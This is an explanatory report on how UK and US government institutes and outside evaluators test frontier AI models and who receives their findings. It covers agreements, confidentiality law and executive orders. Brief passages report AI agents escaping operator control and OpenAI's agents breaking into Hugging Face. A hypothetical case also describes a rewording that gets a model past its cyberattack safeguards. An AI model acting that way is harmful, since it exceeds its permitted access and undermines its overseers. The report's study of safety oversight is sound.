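# Who receives the results when government institutes and outside evaluators test frontier AI models

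## Who tests frontier models, and what reporting terms decide

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI build these models and sometimes let outsiders test a new one before its public release. The testers look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and try to get past the safeguards meant to keep users from drawing on those abilities. They include the AI Security Institute, part of the British government; a centre within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards; and private organisations such as METR, a non-profit.

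The testers' agreements with the companies cover access to the model and the reporting of findings. The reporting terms set who receives the findings, when and in what form, and who may disclose them. A finding can change a release only if it reaches someone with the power to change that release, and the reporting terms partly determine whether it does.

The public seldom sees these terms. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that developers usually grant access to non-public information through custom contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. Several of these researchers work at METR or Apollo Research, both private evaluators, so they have firsthand knowledge of the field and an interest in its growth.

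### The parties

Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. They define a developer as a company that trains such a model from scratch or significantly extends an existing one, which excludes firms that only build products on someone else's model.

Inside a developer, a finding may have to pass through several people. Technical staff prepare the model for testing and work with the evaluators day to day. A safety lead, whose title varies by company, judges what the results mean for the release. Executives decide whether and when to release the model, and the board of directors oversees the executives. A board committee or a separate body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, may also have some oversight. The term "board-level body" covers the board, its committees and these separate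 bodies.

Third-party evaluators are non-governmental organisations that test a developer's models or examine its practices. They are independent of the developer but need its consent. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* noted in November 2026 that the big AI companies can limit the evaluators' access and do without their evaluations.

The two government institutes also rely on voluntary agreements, though their own superiors may want the results. AP reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that staff at the US centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If that is right, findings could reach the White House without any change in the centre's agreements with developers. AP did not report that any test results had gone there.

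### From Bletchley to the renamed institutes

The institutes date back to Britain's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In a speech there, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, complained that only the companies developing new AI models had so far tested them for safety (UK government, 2023).

On the second day, ten countries, the European Union and a group of companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI backed a voluntary plan for testing, set out in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Governments recognised a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate the frontier models developed in their own countries, before and after deployment, with particular attention to national security and public safety. They also planned to share the outcomes with other countries where the developer would deploy the model, "where sharing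 can be done safely, securely and appropriately". That is the only passage about who receives results, and it concerns governments. The plan does not mention company boards or arrange for results to reach any particular person inside a company.

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) at the summit. The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute (US AISI) within NIST, following President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. By February 2024 the British institute had begun pre-deployment testing, according to the UK AI Security Institute's dated list of posts. In April the two institutes agreed to test models jointly and share research insights and model access. At the end of the year they published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. By then the US institute had signed a memorandum of understanding with each company. Such a memorandum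 sets out in writing how two parties intend to cooperate, usually without legal force.

Both institutes changed their names in 2025. On 14 February Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* ties the new name to risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and child sexual abuse, and rules out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work would not change.

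On 3 June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced that US AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the centre would be industry's main government contact for testing and would make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators.

Neither announcement specified who would receive test results. The Commerce Department did say that CAISI would coordinate its evaluations with bodies including the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. Some findings presumably reach them, but the department did not say so.

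The American centre has since changed its name again. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence"; Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* reproduces the order. By mid-October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists nearly the same tasks as Lutnick had listed for CAISI. The order does not require anyone to alter existing contracts, so older agreements may still carry an older name.

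### Five questions about any arrangement

Five questions bring out what an arrangement provides:

1. Who receives the findings?
2. When do they receive them, relative to the model's release?
3. What stays confidential?
4. Who controls publication?
5. What happens if the company ignores a serious finding?

Reporting terms need to specify which people receive the results, because "the company" may mean one engineer or the chief executive and the directors. Timing also matters, because most of the easy remedies, such as a short delay or a stronger filter, are available only before launch. A report that arrives a month after launch can still lead to a repair, but by then users have the model.

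Confidentiality is often justified. A full account of how a safeguard failed can show others how to defeat it, and a test may expose trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose giving the full report to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators, and a summary or redacted copy to the public. Under this proposal, the need to keep a finding from the public would not justify keeping it from directors.

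Developers can have different degrees of control over publication. A right to approve publication lets a developer decide whether the report appears at all, while a right to redact only lets it remove specified information, such as the wording of a successful attack, but not suppress the conclusion. Many agreements might also let the developer correct factual errors before publication, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as long as the company cannot use this to influence the conclusions.

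The last question is whether the evaluator can escalate a serious or unresolved finding, which means sending it to someone with more authority, such as a board or a government body. An agreement can allow or even require this. If it does neither, the evaluator has to work out whether the confidentiality clause forbids it.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to launch a model on 30 June. On 16 June, an outside evaluator discovers that a particular rewording of a request gets the model to help plan a cyberattack, which its safeguards should prevent. The rewording works in 40 of 50 attempts.

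The agreement determines whom the evaluator tells and how soon. If it requires only a final report on 7 July, the company may launch before hearing of the failure. If it requires notice of serious findings within a day, the developer's technical contact knows by 17 June. Brundage and colleagues cite real cases in which pre-deployment tests by the British and American institutes identified safety problems, which the developers then addressed before release.

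The technical contact can now block that particular rewording, mark the problem as fixed and tell nobody else, unless an internal rule prevents it. The company might, for instance, require staff to report every serious safeguard failure to the safety lead, even if they think they have fixed it. Alternatively, the agreement could name the safety lead as a second recipient, so that she receives the finding whatever the contact thinks of it.

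Suppose she has it on 18 June. She tests the repaired model and finds that other rewordings still work, but she has no authority to delay the launch. The release procedure determines whether the executives hear of the problem. If they must read a written assessment with the outside findings attached, they will know before they approve anything. If the procedure requires only her signature, she can sign without telling them her doubts. She may well feel pressure to do so. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off prematurely to meet deployment timelines.

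In October 2026 NIST and two US security agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escape their operators' control. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises them. They include a risk assessment before any training run, evaluation or deployment, and the work should start only when leadership is satisfied. A company that followed this advice would leave the decision to its executives, but it would still need a rule that the evaluator's findings must reach them. Otherwise they could approve the work without knowing about a failure the evaluator had found.

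In this version the executives know about the failure, and on 22 June they decide to launch on time and repair the safeguards afterwards. Perhaps they are right, and the attack is less useful to criminals than the evaluator fears. The board could examine that judgement only if it learned of it. One company's governance policy might require management to tell the directors before any launch that goes ahead with an unresolved outside finding. Another's might promise them only a quarterly summary of safety work, so they would read about the failure after the launch, probably in a sentence or two. The evaluator could bypass the executives only if the agreement let it write to the board directly.

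A right to approve publication would let the developer block the evaluator's report entirely. A review period can block it temporarily. If the evaluator sends a draft on 20 June and the company has 30 days to comment, the report can't appear until 20 July, 20 days after the launch on 30 June. A strict confidentiality clause might also keep the evaluator from warning a government institute, unless it made an exception for serious risks.

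### What each kind of evidence can show

Most of the five questions could be answered from a signed agreement, but few such agreements are public. The evidence therefore comes mainly from other documents, and some of it is much weaker than it looks.

A press release shows that an agreement exists and who the parties are, but not its clauses. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the release about the 2024 memoranda, says that the institute planned to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on possible safety improvements. It does not say who at either company would get the feedback, or how long before a launch. Such releases also go out of date. In May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that CAISI had renegotiated the two 2024 agreements.

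Press releases can also make an arrangement sound firmer than it is. After Bletchley, the UK government announced that countries and companies had "agreed a ground-breaking plan", but the statement itself records what the participants recognised, what the governments planned to do and a shared ambition. Sometimes there is no public text to compare. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

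Published test reports are better evidence of what happened. They show what the testers examined and what they chose, or had permission, to disclose, and the dates may show whether they finished before the release. But the reports are poor evidence of what the testers left out, and Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely makes clear whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding. A published report also does not show whether the company's directors received it or a fuller version.

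Evaluators can describe their own contracts at first hand, so their accounts are the closest substitute for the missing clauses. But an evaluator may be bound by confidentiality and may hope for more work from the same company, and one contract is weak evidence of what the next contains. In an embedded assessment, evaluators work inside a company with access like an employee's and can check whether staff follow the internal rules. Their evidence covers only the period of the visit and the records they saw.

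A company's safety framework or board charter shows what the company has promised. A charter that entitles directors to outside test results is evidence that they have a right to ask for them, and perhaps that management has a duty to supply them, but not that any director read them. Evidence of that would have to come from minutes, a dated board paper or a director's own testimony. Similarly, a statute establishes a duty but doesn't show whether anyone has complied. News reports that rely on unnamed officials, like AP's on the US centre, can reveal practices that no official document mentions, but readers cannot check them.

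The full text of the Bletchley statement is public and doesn't mention company boards, which is good evidence that the participants made no provision for them there. A press release that doesn't mention boards doesn't support the same conclusion about the memorandum it describes, because the memorandum might name the board as a recipient and the press office might have left that out.

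## What US officials have disclosed about their testing agreements

### The 2024 memoranda

On 29 August 2024 NIST announced that its AI Safety Institute had signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, the first agreements of their kind between the US government and AI companies. Each set up a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after their public release. The institute would also work with each company on research into how to evaluate the models' capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks.

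NIST said the agreements provided for access and joint research. It was less definite about the results, saying only that the institute "plans to provide feedback", working closely with the British institute. The difference in wording may only be press-office style. The companies had an obvious interest in hearing what the testers found, and the memoranda could well require the institute to tell them. But NIST announced only an intention, so it's unclear from the announcement whether withholding a finding would have broken a promise.

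British officials probably saw at least some of the American results, since they could hardly have helped prepare feedback on a model without them. NIST did not explain what the companies had agreed to about sharing results with the British.

The memoranda might answer these questions, but NIST would not share them. Nextgov/FCW reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* that a spokesperson at the time cited "commercial sensitivities". It is unclear which clauses the spokesperson had in mind, or whether the companies had asked for secrecy. No copy released under the Freedom of Information Act has come to light since, though an unnoticed copy could still be in a court file. Letters from members of Congress about the US centre in the summer of 2026 mainly concerned its published findings.

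In September 2025, NIST (2025) reported that CAISI, as the institute was by then called, and the UK institute had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to identify security issues in the companies' systems. Both companies published posts describing security improvements they had made as a result. This is good evidence that the findings reached the companies' engineers, or someone who instructed them, but it doesn't show whether the findings reached directors, because engineers can fix a security flaw without the board hearing of it.

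### What the law allows NIST to withhold

The spokesperson used the phrase "commercial sensitivities" in answering a journalist, and it has no fixed legal meaning. Under the Freedom of Information Act, federal agencies must release records to anyone who formally requests them unless one of nine exemptions applies. The fourth exemption is closest to the spokesperson's phrase. It protects trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information "obtained from a person", which can be a company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that such information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

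A developer's technical description of an unreleased model would easily meet that standard. A test result is a harder case because the institute's own staff produce it, rather than obtaining it from the company. However, a detailed result may reveal something the company did supply, such as how a filter works. The memorandum is a mixed case because both sides negotiated it.

When the exemption covers part of a record, the agency must still release whatever it can reasonably separate from that part. NIST might well be entitled to redact a passage on how its staff connect to a company's servers, but it would have more trouble justifying the redaction of a clause that only specifies that test findings go to the head of safety.

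The Trade Secrets Act gives officials another reason for caution. A federal employee who discloses a company's confidential business information without legal authority commits a crime, and can face a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. The Act generally forbids the release of such information, which the fourth exemption only permits an agency to withhold. Both laws protect a company's information from outsiders, so neither is a reason to keep results about a company's model from its own board, unless the report also contains a rival's confidential data.

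A third set of rules covers cooperative research and development agreements. Under the Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986, a federal laboratory can sign one with a company and contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but not money. The laboratory may not disclose confidential commercial information the company brings to the work. For up to five years, the agency may also protect information the research produces, if it would have been confidential coming from the company. This would protect test results much more securely than the fourth exemption does.

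The Freedom of Information Act and the Trade Secrets Act certainly apply to NIST and its staff, as they do to other federal agencies. The fourth exemption of the Freedom of Information Act may cover the memoranda, but no agency decision or court ruling that applies it to them has come to light. The cooperative research rules may also apply. NIST described the work with Anthropic and OpenAI as collaborative research, which is what cooperative research agreements are for, but it called the documents memoranda of understanding, and the five-year protection depends on the type of agreement.

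The Freedom of Information Act expressly gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress, so a committee could demand the agreements in full. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will run the committees from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the subjects that Democrats and outside groups want to investigate. The testing agreements would be a natural request in such an inquiry.

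### The 2026 agreements and the other agencies

By then the 2024 texts were out of date, so they may not show what binds the parties today. When CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, it said it had renegotiated the earlier ones to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. In Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson said the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs".

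NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* gives more detail about the testing arrangements than the August 2024 announcement. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. The new agreements cover testing before deployment, assessment after deployment and other research. NIST added that the agreements leave room to respond quickly to advances in AI, so the parties may be able to change how they work without announcing a new agreement.

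Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. This lets testers measure capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide, such as whether a model can help design a pathogen. The records of these tests may contain dangerous instructions, so there is a case for limiting who reads them in full, even inside the company. Directors could still receive the conclusions.

NIST said that sharing information under the agreements is meant to bring about voluntary improvements to the companies' products and to give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and of international competition in AI. The second purpose requires results to go beyond the testing team, since the government would not gain that understanding if only a few evaluators at NIST saw them.

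Evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's tests, and they regularly provide feedback through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes. Officials who join an evaluation presumably see its results firsthand. The taskforce presumably receives some information too, though NIST did not specify whether "feedback" means findings about a particular model or suggestions about how to test.

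It is also unclear who else can then receive the results. Suppose a chemist from the Department of Energy joins a test of an unreleased model and finds that it gives unusually good advice on making a nerve agent. The agreement might let her brief her superiors, or it might confine the result to the people in the test. It might also require CAISI to tell the developer whenever another agency receives the result. NIST has published no rule on this, and its May announcement does not list the agencies on the taskforce.

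The agreements also support testing in classified environments. Officials may give classified information only to people with a security clearance and a need to know it. If a result is itself classified, a company's technical lead might be cleared to read it when the chief executive and directors are not. CAISI could avoid this by writing an unclassified version for them, but NIST has not disclosed whether CAISI does so.

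### Executive Order 14409

Four weeks later, on 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave other agencies the lead role in testing AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Section 3 put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of two tasks and gave them 60 days. It required them to consult other bodies, including the Commerce Department, acting through NIST.

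The agencies' first task was to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' advanced cyber capabilities with a standard set of tests. They were also to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides whether a model crosses it. The order directs the agencies to share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate".

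Those seven words are the order's only provision on who outside government receives results. They let the agencies decide whether sharing a particular assessment is appropriate. They also don't limit sharing to the company that built the model, so on a literal reading another developer could receive the assessment, though the Trade Secrets Act would restrict what the agencies could pass on. A company that received nothing could not use the order to demand its results, because a closing clause states that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

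The agencies' second task was to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A developer could ask the government whether a model it was building met the threshold. The developer could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", selected organisations that get early access. Trump specified that this section does not authorise a compulsory licence or clearance.

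The order sets no date for reporting back to the developer. If a company planned to give trusted partners a model on 31 October, the government could have it from 1 October. An assessment that took the full 30 days would arrive just as those partners got the model. The company might still have time to act before the later public launch, but how much would depend on its own schedule.

Government access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. In context, these seem to protect the developer, which is handing over an unreleased product. The framework is left to settle whether they also stop the developer from disclosing what the government found. The law is clearer on anything the agencies properly classify than on the memoranda, because the first exemption in the Freedom of Information Act covers classified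 information.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. She proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, because they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. She concedes that adding another assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts and secure facilities.

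Her objection is a good one and applies to the companies as well as the public. A developer told only that its model was "covered" could not check that judgement without the underlying results, which the agencies might not consider appropriate to share. Independent assessors could correct a wrong judgement, but under the order the agencies would still decide whom at the company to tell.

### The pause in publication

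In June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that the administration had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the national cyber director and the president's science adviser about the reported directive and asked them to let CAISI resume publication (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

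The pause was not complete, at least at first. In August, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, complained of reports that CAISI had stopped including information on content manipulation in its latest evaluations of Chinese models (Khanna, 2026, *Khanna letter to Commerce on CAISI*). His complaint, and his quotation from a July evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3, indicate that the centre was still publishing some evaluations. Anyone can download Kimi K3, so CAISI needed no agreement with its maker to test it, and reports of this kind give no information about the reporting terms for American companies.

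By November the centre, now called CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, which left the head of NIST as acting director. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

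Some critics told AP that findings could be altered or muted in deference to the industry if staff report informally to the White House. Others thought that closer contact with the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, because a finding that reaches the president's staff is more likely to affect policy than one that stays at NIST, but they would also have more opportunity to suppress it.

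The pause also shows that a developer's consent may not be enough for publication. Even if a memorandum gave Anthropic or OpenAI the right to approve a report, and the company approved it, the report would stay unpublished if the administration objected. Withholding a particular finding is reasonable if officials are right that it would help attackers. It is harder to justify pausing all reports on that ground while an order is implemented, because the pause applies regardless of what a report contains. Neither restriction would necessarily prevent CAISI from sending its results to the developer, and the accounts of the pause concern only public reports.

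### The framework that remains unpublished

The frontier developers saw at least part of the voluntary framework before the public did. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a 27 July report by The Information that the White House had shared a draft with the developers, who were giving feedback. There was still no public draft at the end of the month.

The 60 days ran out on 1 August. On 3 August a White House official confirmed to CBS News that the administration had finalised the framework and would discuss it with industry the next day, but gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the agencies had met their deadline and described the tests as cybersecurity assessments that were voluntary for developers. *White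 House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) noted that the White House had not disclosed the framework document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using the framework.

Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on the same day, asking for an unclassified explanation of its policy on limiting access to advanced models, with a classified annex if necessary. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that the administration had forced Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a restriction it had since lifted, and that OpenAI had limited public access to GPT-5.6 after talks with officials. The senators called the process a black box and argued that customers unsure of their access to American models might turn to Chinese ones.

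No public information connects either restriction to a particular test result, but the restrictions may still affect companies' willingness to take part. A developer that volunteers a model for testing would want to know whether a bad result will stay with the testers, go to officials who can restrict sales, or lead only to a request for repairs. The framework may answer this for the companies that have read it, but their customers and most of Congress apparently don't have access to it.

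On 10 September CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the framework, and no report of a release had appeared by 4 December. Meanwhile, the administration changed some of the institutions around the framework: Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the US centre took its present name. The order itself seems unchanged, since Liu was still proposing amendments to it in October and no revised version has appeared.

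It is also unclear how the framework fits with the CAISI agreements. An evaluation under Google DeepMind's agreement might count as government access under the framework, or the company might have to submit the same model twice. Two groups of officials could then hold different results on the same model, under different confidentiality terms, and each might assume the other had told the company.

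### Recipients inside the companies

No official US text published so far specifies which person, post or board inside a company receives government test results. In 2024 NIST planned to give feedback "to Anthropic and OpenAI". Its May 2026 announcement described information-sharing in general terms, and Trump's order refers to "AI developers". Each of these wordings could cover either a message to an engineer or a briefing for the whole board.

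Two texts from the autumn of 2026 come closer, but they deal with other matters. The voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October mention a company's senior leadership, which has to be satisfied with the risk before work starts. But the reporting they recommend goes from companies to the government. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, companies would voluntarily tell CAISSI and an NSA centre about incidents and near misses. The other text is the White House's 3 December statement on its accord with AI companies, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Under the statement, an independent committee of each company's board aims to meet by 31 January 2027, but its purpose is to review compliance with the accord.

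Trump's order is public in full, and it does not require that results go to any particular person at a company. The agreements behind the two NIST announcements could still name the head of safety or the directors as recipients, and so could the framework. If The Information's report is correct, the frontier developers read a draft of the framework in July, so they know whether it names anyone.

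## What is known of the UK institute's arrangements

### Access by consent

The British institute has no more legal power over developers than the American one, but it has published more about how it handles results. Its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), presented the founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, to Parliament in November 2023. In it, DSIT planned to exchange information with companies voluntarily. The institute would not be a regulator and would take no responsibility for release decisions. A developer can therefore refuse to hand over a model, or hand it over and release it regardless of what the institute finds.

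In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. The minister's reply, Clark's *AI Security Institute* (2025), began with the principle that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Oversight at the point of use does little for pre-deployment testing, because an unreleased model has no customers yet.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026, the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to the AI minister. She asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and whether the government was considering statutory requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The institute still had no power to compel access on 17 November, when *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) described it as relying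 on the companies' goodwill.

In the institute's first year, outsiders could not easily tell how willing companies were to cooperate with it. Anthropic disclosed in June 2024 that it had let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch, which MLex's *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* called "a rare move". The phrase could mean that companies rarely shared their models or that they rarely disclosed it.

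The depth of access was also disputed. In an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, one critic inferred that Anthropic had given the institute only the shallowest access, reasoning that the company would have mentioned anything deeper. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. Anthropic's silence is weak evidence, but the worry about shallow access is sound, since refusals can hide a model's abilities from testers.

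The institute's staff asked for deeper access in October 2024. They wrote in AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that good tests require a version of the model without trained refusals, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and regular technical discussions with the developer. Anthropic seems to have provided much of this by September 2025. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026) reports that the company said then that government researchers had received systems at several stages of development, non-public configurations and internal security information.

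### What the institute returns, publishes and withholds

The institute set out a short disclosure policy in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (February 2024). The institute gives companies feedback but does not guarantee that it is accurate. It aims to publish a selection of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national security information. It keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent people from manipulating the tests.

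The policy does not mention any right for developers to approve or redact a report. Developers probably still have some influence, since the institute's staff would often have to ask them which details were proprietary. Whether a developer could use this to delay a whole report would depend on its contract.

The October 2024 post called for enough time to test a model, check the results and report back to the developer before deployment. It divided testing into three tiers. Light testing is automated and takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. If it produces a concerning or surprising result, the institute moves to standard testing, which adds manual work and takes another one to two weeks. Elevated testing can take several weeks. It brings in outside experts to probe the model at length and sometimes includes studies of how much the model helps human users.

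To save time, staff write and approve a draft report, including the kinds of headline claims they expect to make, before they receive the model. The post mentions research directors and external advisers reviewing this preparation, but nobody from the developer.

Few people inside the institute see the results of any one test. Staff work in groups whose members are listed by name, and they use separate code names for each main AI company and each pre-deployment exercise. These precautions mainly protect developers' secrets.

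The institute wants to keep some information about its tests from developers. It seeks guarantees that a company will not log the questions testers put to a model, presumably because the company could otherwise train the model to do well on them. But engineers may struggle to fix safeguards if they are told only what kind of request the safeguards failed on. In 2024 the institute was still working out with companies how much detail they needed.

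The institute also said it was "developing our understanding" of how to disclose findings that might relate to national security. This was a serious gap, because a developer needs to know before launch if its model can help someone make a chemical weapon, yet officials might hesitate to send the details to a private company abroad. The institute has tested many models since then, so it has presumably found some working rule, but its later public statements are more general.

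The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists three groups that receive findings: AI companies, national security partners and international counterparts. The government expects the companies to use the findings to strengthen safeguards and make release decisions. A finding presumably has to reach someone senior to affect a release, but the factsheet describes the contact with companies as "day-to-day engagement", which sounds more like conversations with safety staff than reports to a board.

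Members of Parliament have to ask for information. In July 2026 the Commons business committee requested a meeting with the institute. The committee's chair complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026) that the institute did not confirm one until September, when it offered a date in the parliamentary recess. The committee was studying AI and the workforce, so this is evidence that the institute was slow to reply to Parliament, not that it refused to share test results.

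### The published memoranda

The British government has published a memorandum of understanding with each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three are mostly about public services, science and economic growth, and deal with the institute only briefly.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the earliest memorandum, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), on 13 February 2025. It has one clause on the institute, under which the parties will continue joint research on what AI systems can do and how to reduce their security risks. The clause doesn't mention testing or results. The only data Anthropic is expected to contribute under the memorandum comes from its Economic Index, which tracks how people use its models.

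DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (July 2025) states that the collaboration "may include" a new technical information-sharing programme between OpenAI and the institute, and work to deepen knowledge across government of model capabilities and risks. If the programme went ahead, information about OpenAI's models could spread well beyond the institute, but the memorandum does not specify what OpenAI would get in return.

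DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (December 2025) is the most specific of the three. Google DeepMind agreed to an "enhanced technical information exchange" with the institute on what frontier models can do and their effects in the world, and to give it "priority technical access" to its frontier models. The memorandum does not define priority access, so the company could arguably satisfy it by providing a model on launch day. The arrangement lasts 36 months. The memorandum's only rules on handling information concern data privacy and personal data, so they would rarely cover a test result.

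None of these memoranda has a clause on publishing test results or keeping them confidential, and none names a person or board to receive them. Since the full texts are public, this is good evidence that the memoranda do not govern the reporting of tests. The rules may be in other documents, or the parties may be relying on informal understandings.

All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding, and each is "without prejudice" to binding agreements. That phrase leaves room for a separate, enforceable contract on testing, which a developer would probably want before sending an unreleased model to a government. But lawyers routinely insert such phrases, so the wording does not prove that any contract exists.

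Google DeepMind seems to have signed another memorandum with the institute on the same day. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) describes a memorandum devoted to basic safety research, with shared access to the company's models, data and ideas, and joint publications. The published memorandum has no clause on joint publications, and one of the institute's posts from that day is about "a new research MOU". Co-authors normally agree on a text before it appears, so the company would have a say over any joint report, but this alone would not give it a say over the institute's reports on its own tests.

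Anyone can request the testing contracts under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which covers the institute because it is part of a government department. Officials may withhold trade secrets, or information whose release would harm someone's commercial interests, if the public interest favours secrecy. The Act also protects information that another party supplied in confidence, but this exemption generally does not cover a contract that both sides negotiated, because neither supplied it to the other. Officials could also cite national security, though they could more easily justify withholding a description of how the institute connects to an unreleased model than a clause specifying which executive receives the findings.

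### Sharing between governments

The institute's April 2024 agreement with its American counterpart provided for joint testing and staff exchanges, according to AISI. The institute's summary does not list test results separately, but the two institutes could hardly test a model together without sharing the results.

The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June is the earliest public example of results being shared between the British and American institutes. According to Anthropic's model card, which describes the model, UK AISI tested a near-final version before deployment and shared its results with US AISI. The American institute had no agreement with Anthropic until August. A second government could therefore receive the results even if the developer had dealt only with the British institute.

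Anthropic disclosed the transfer itself, so it evidently didn't object. The model card does not state whether the institute needed the company's permission, or whether the Americans received the full results or a summary.

Britain has since made similar arrangements with other countries. In May 2024 the government announced a partnership with Canada's institute to share expertise on testing and exchange staff, according to AISI's progress update that month. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) covers information on emerging capabilities and risks, a category broad enough to include test results.

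### The dispute over who tests first

In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* noted that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, and cited a Financial Times report that similar American organisations had received the model.

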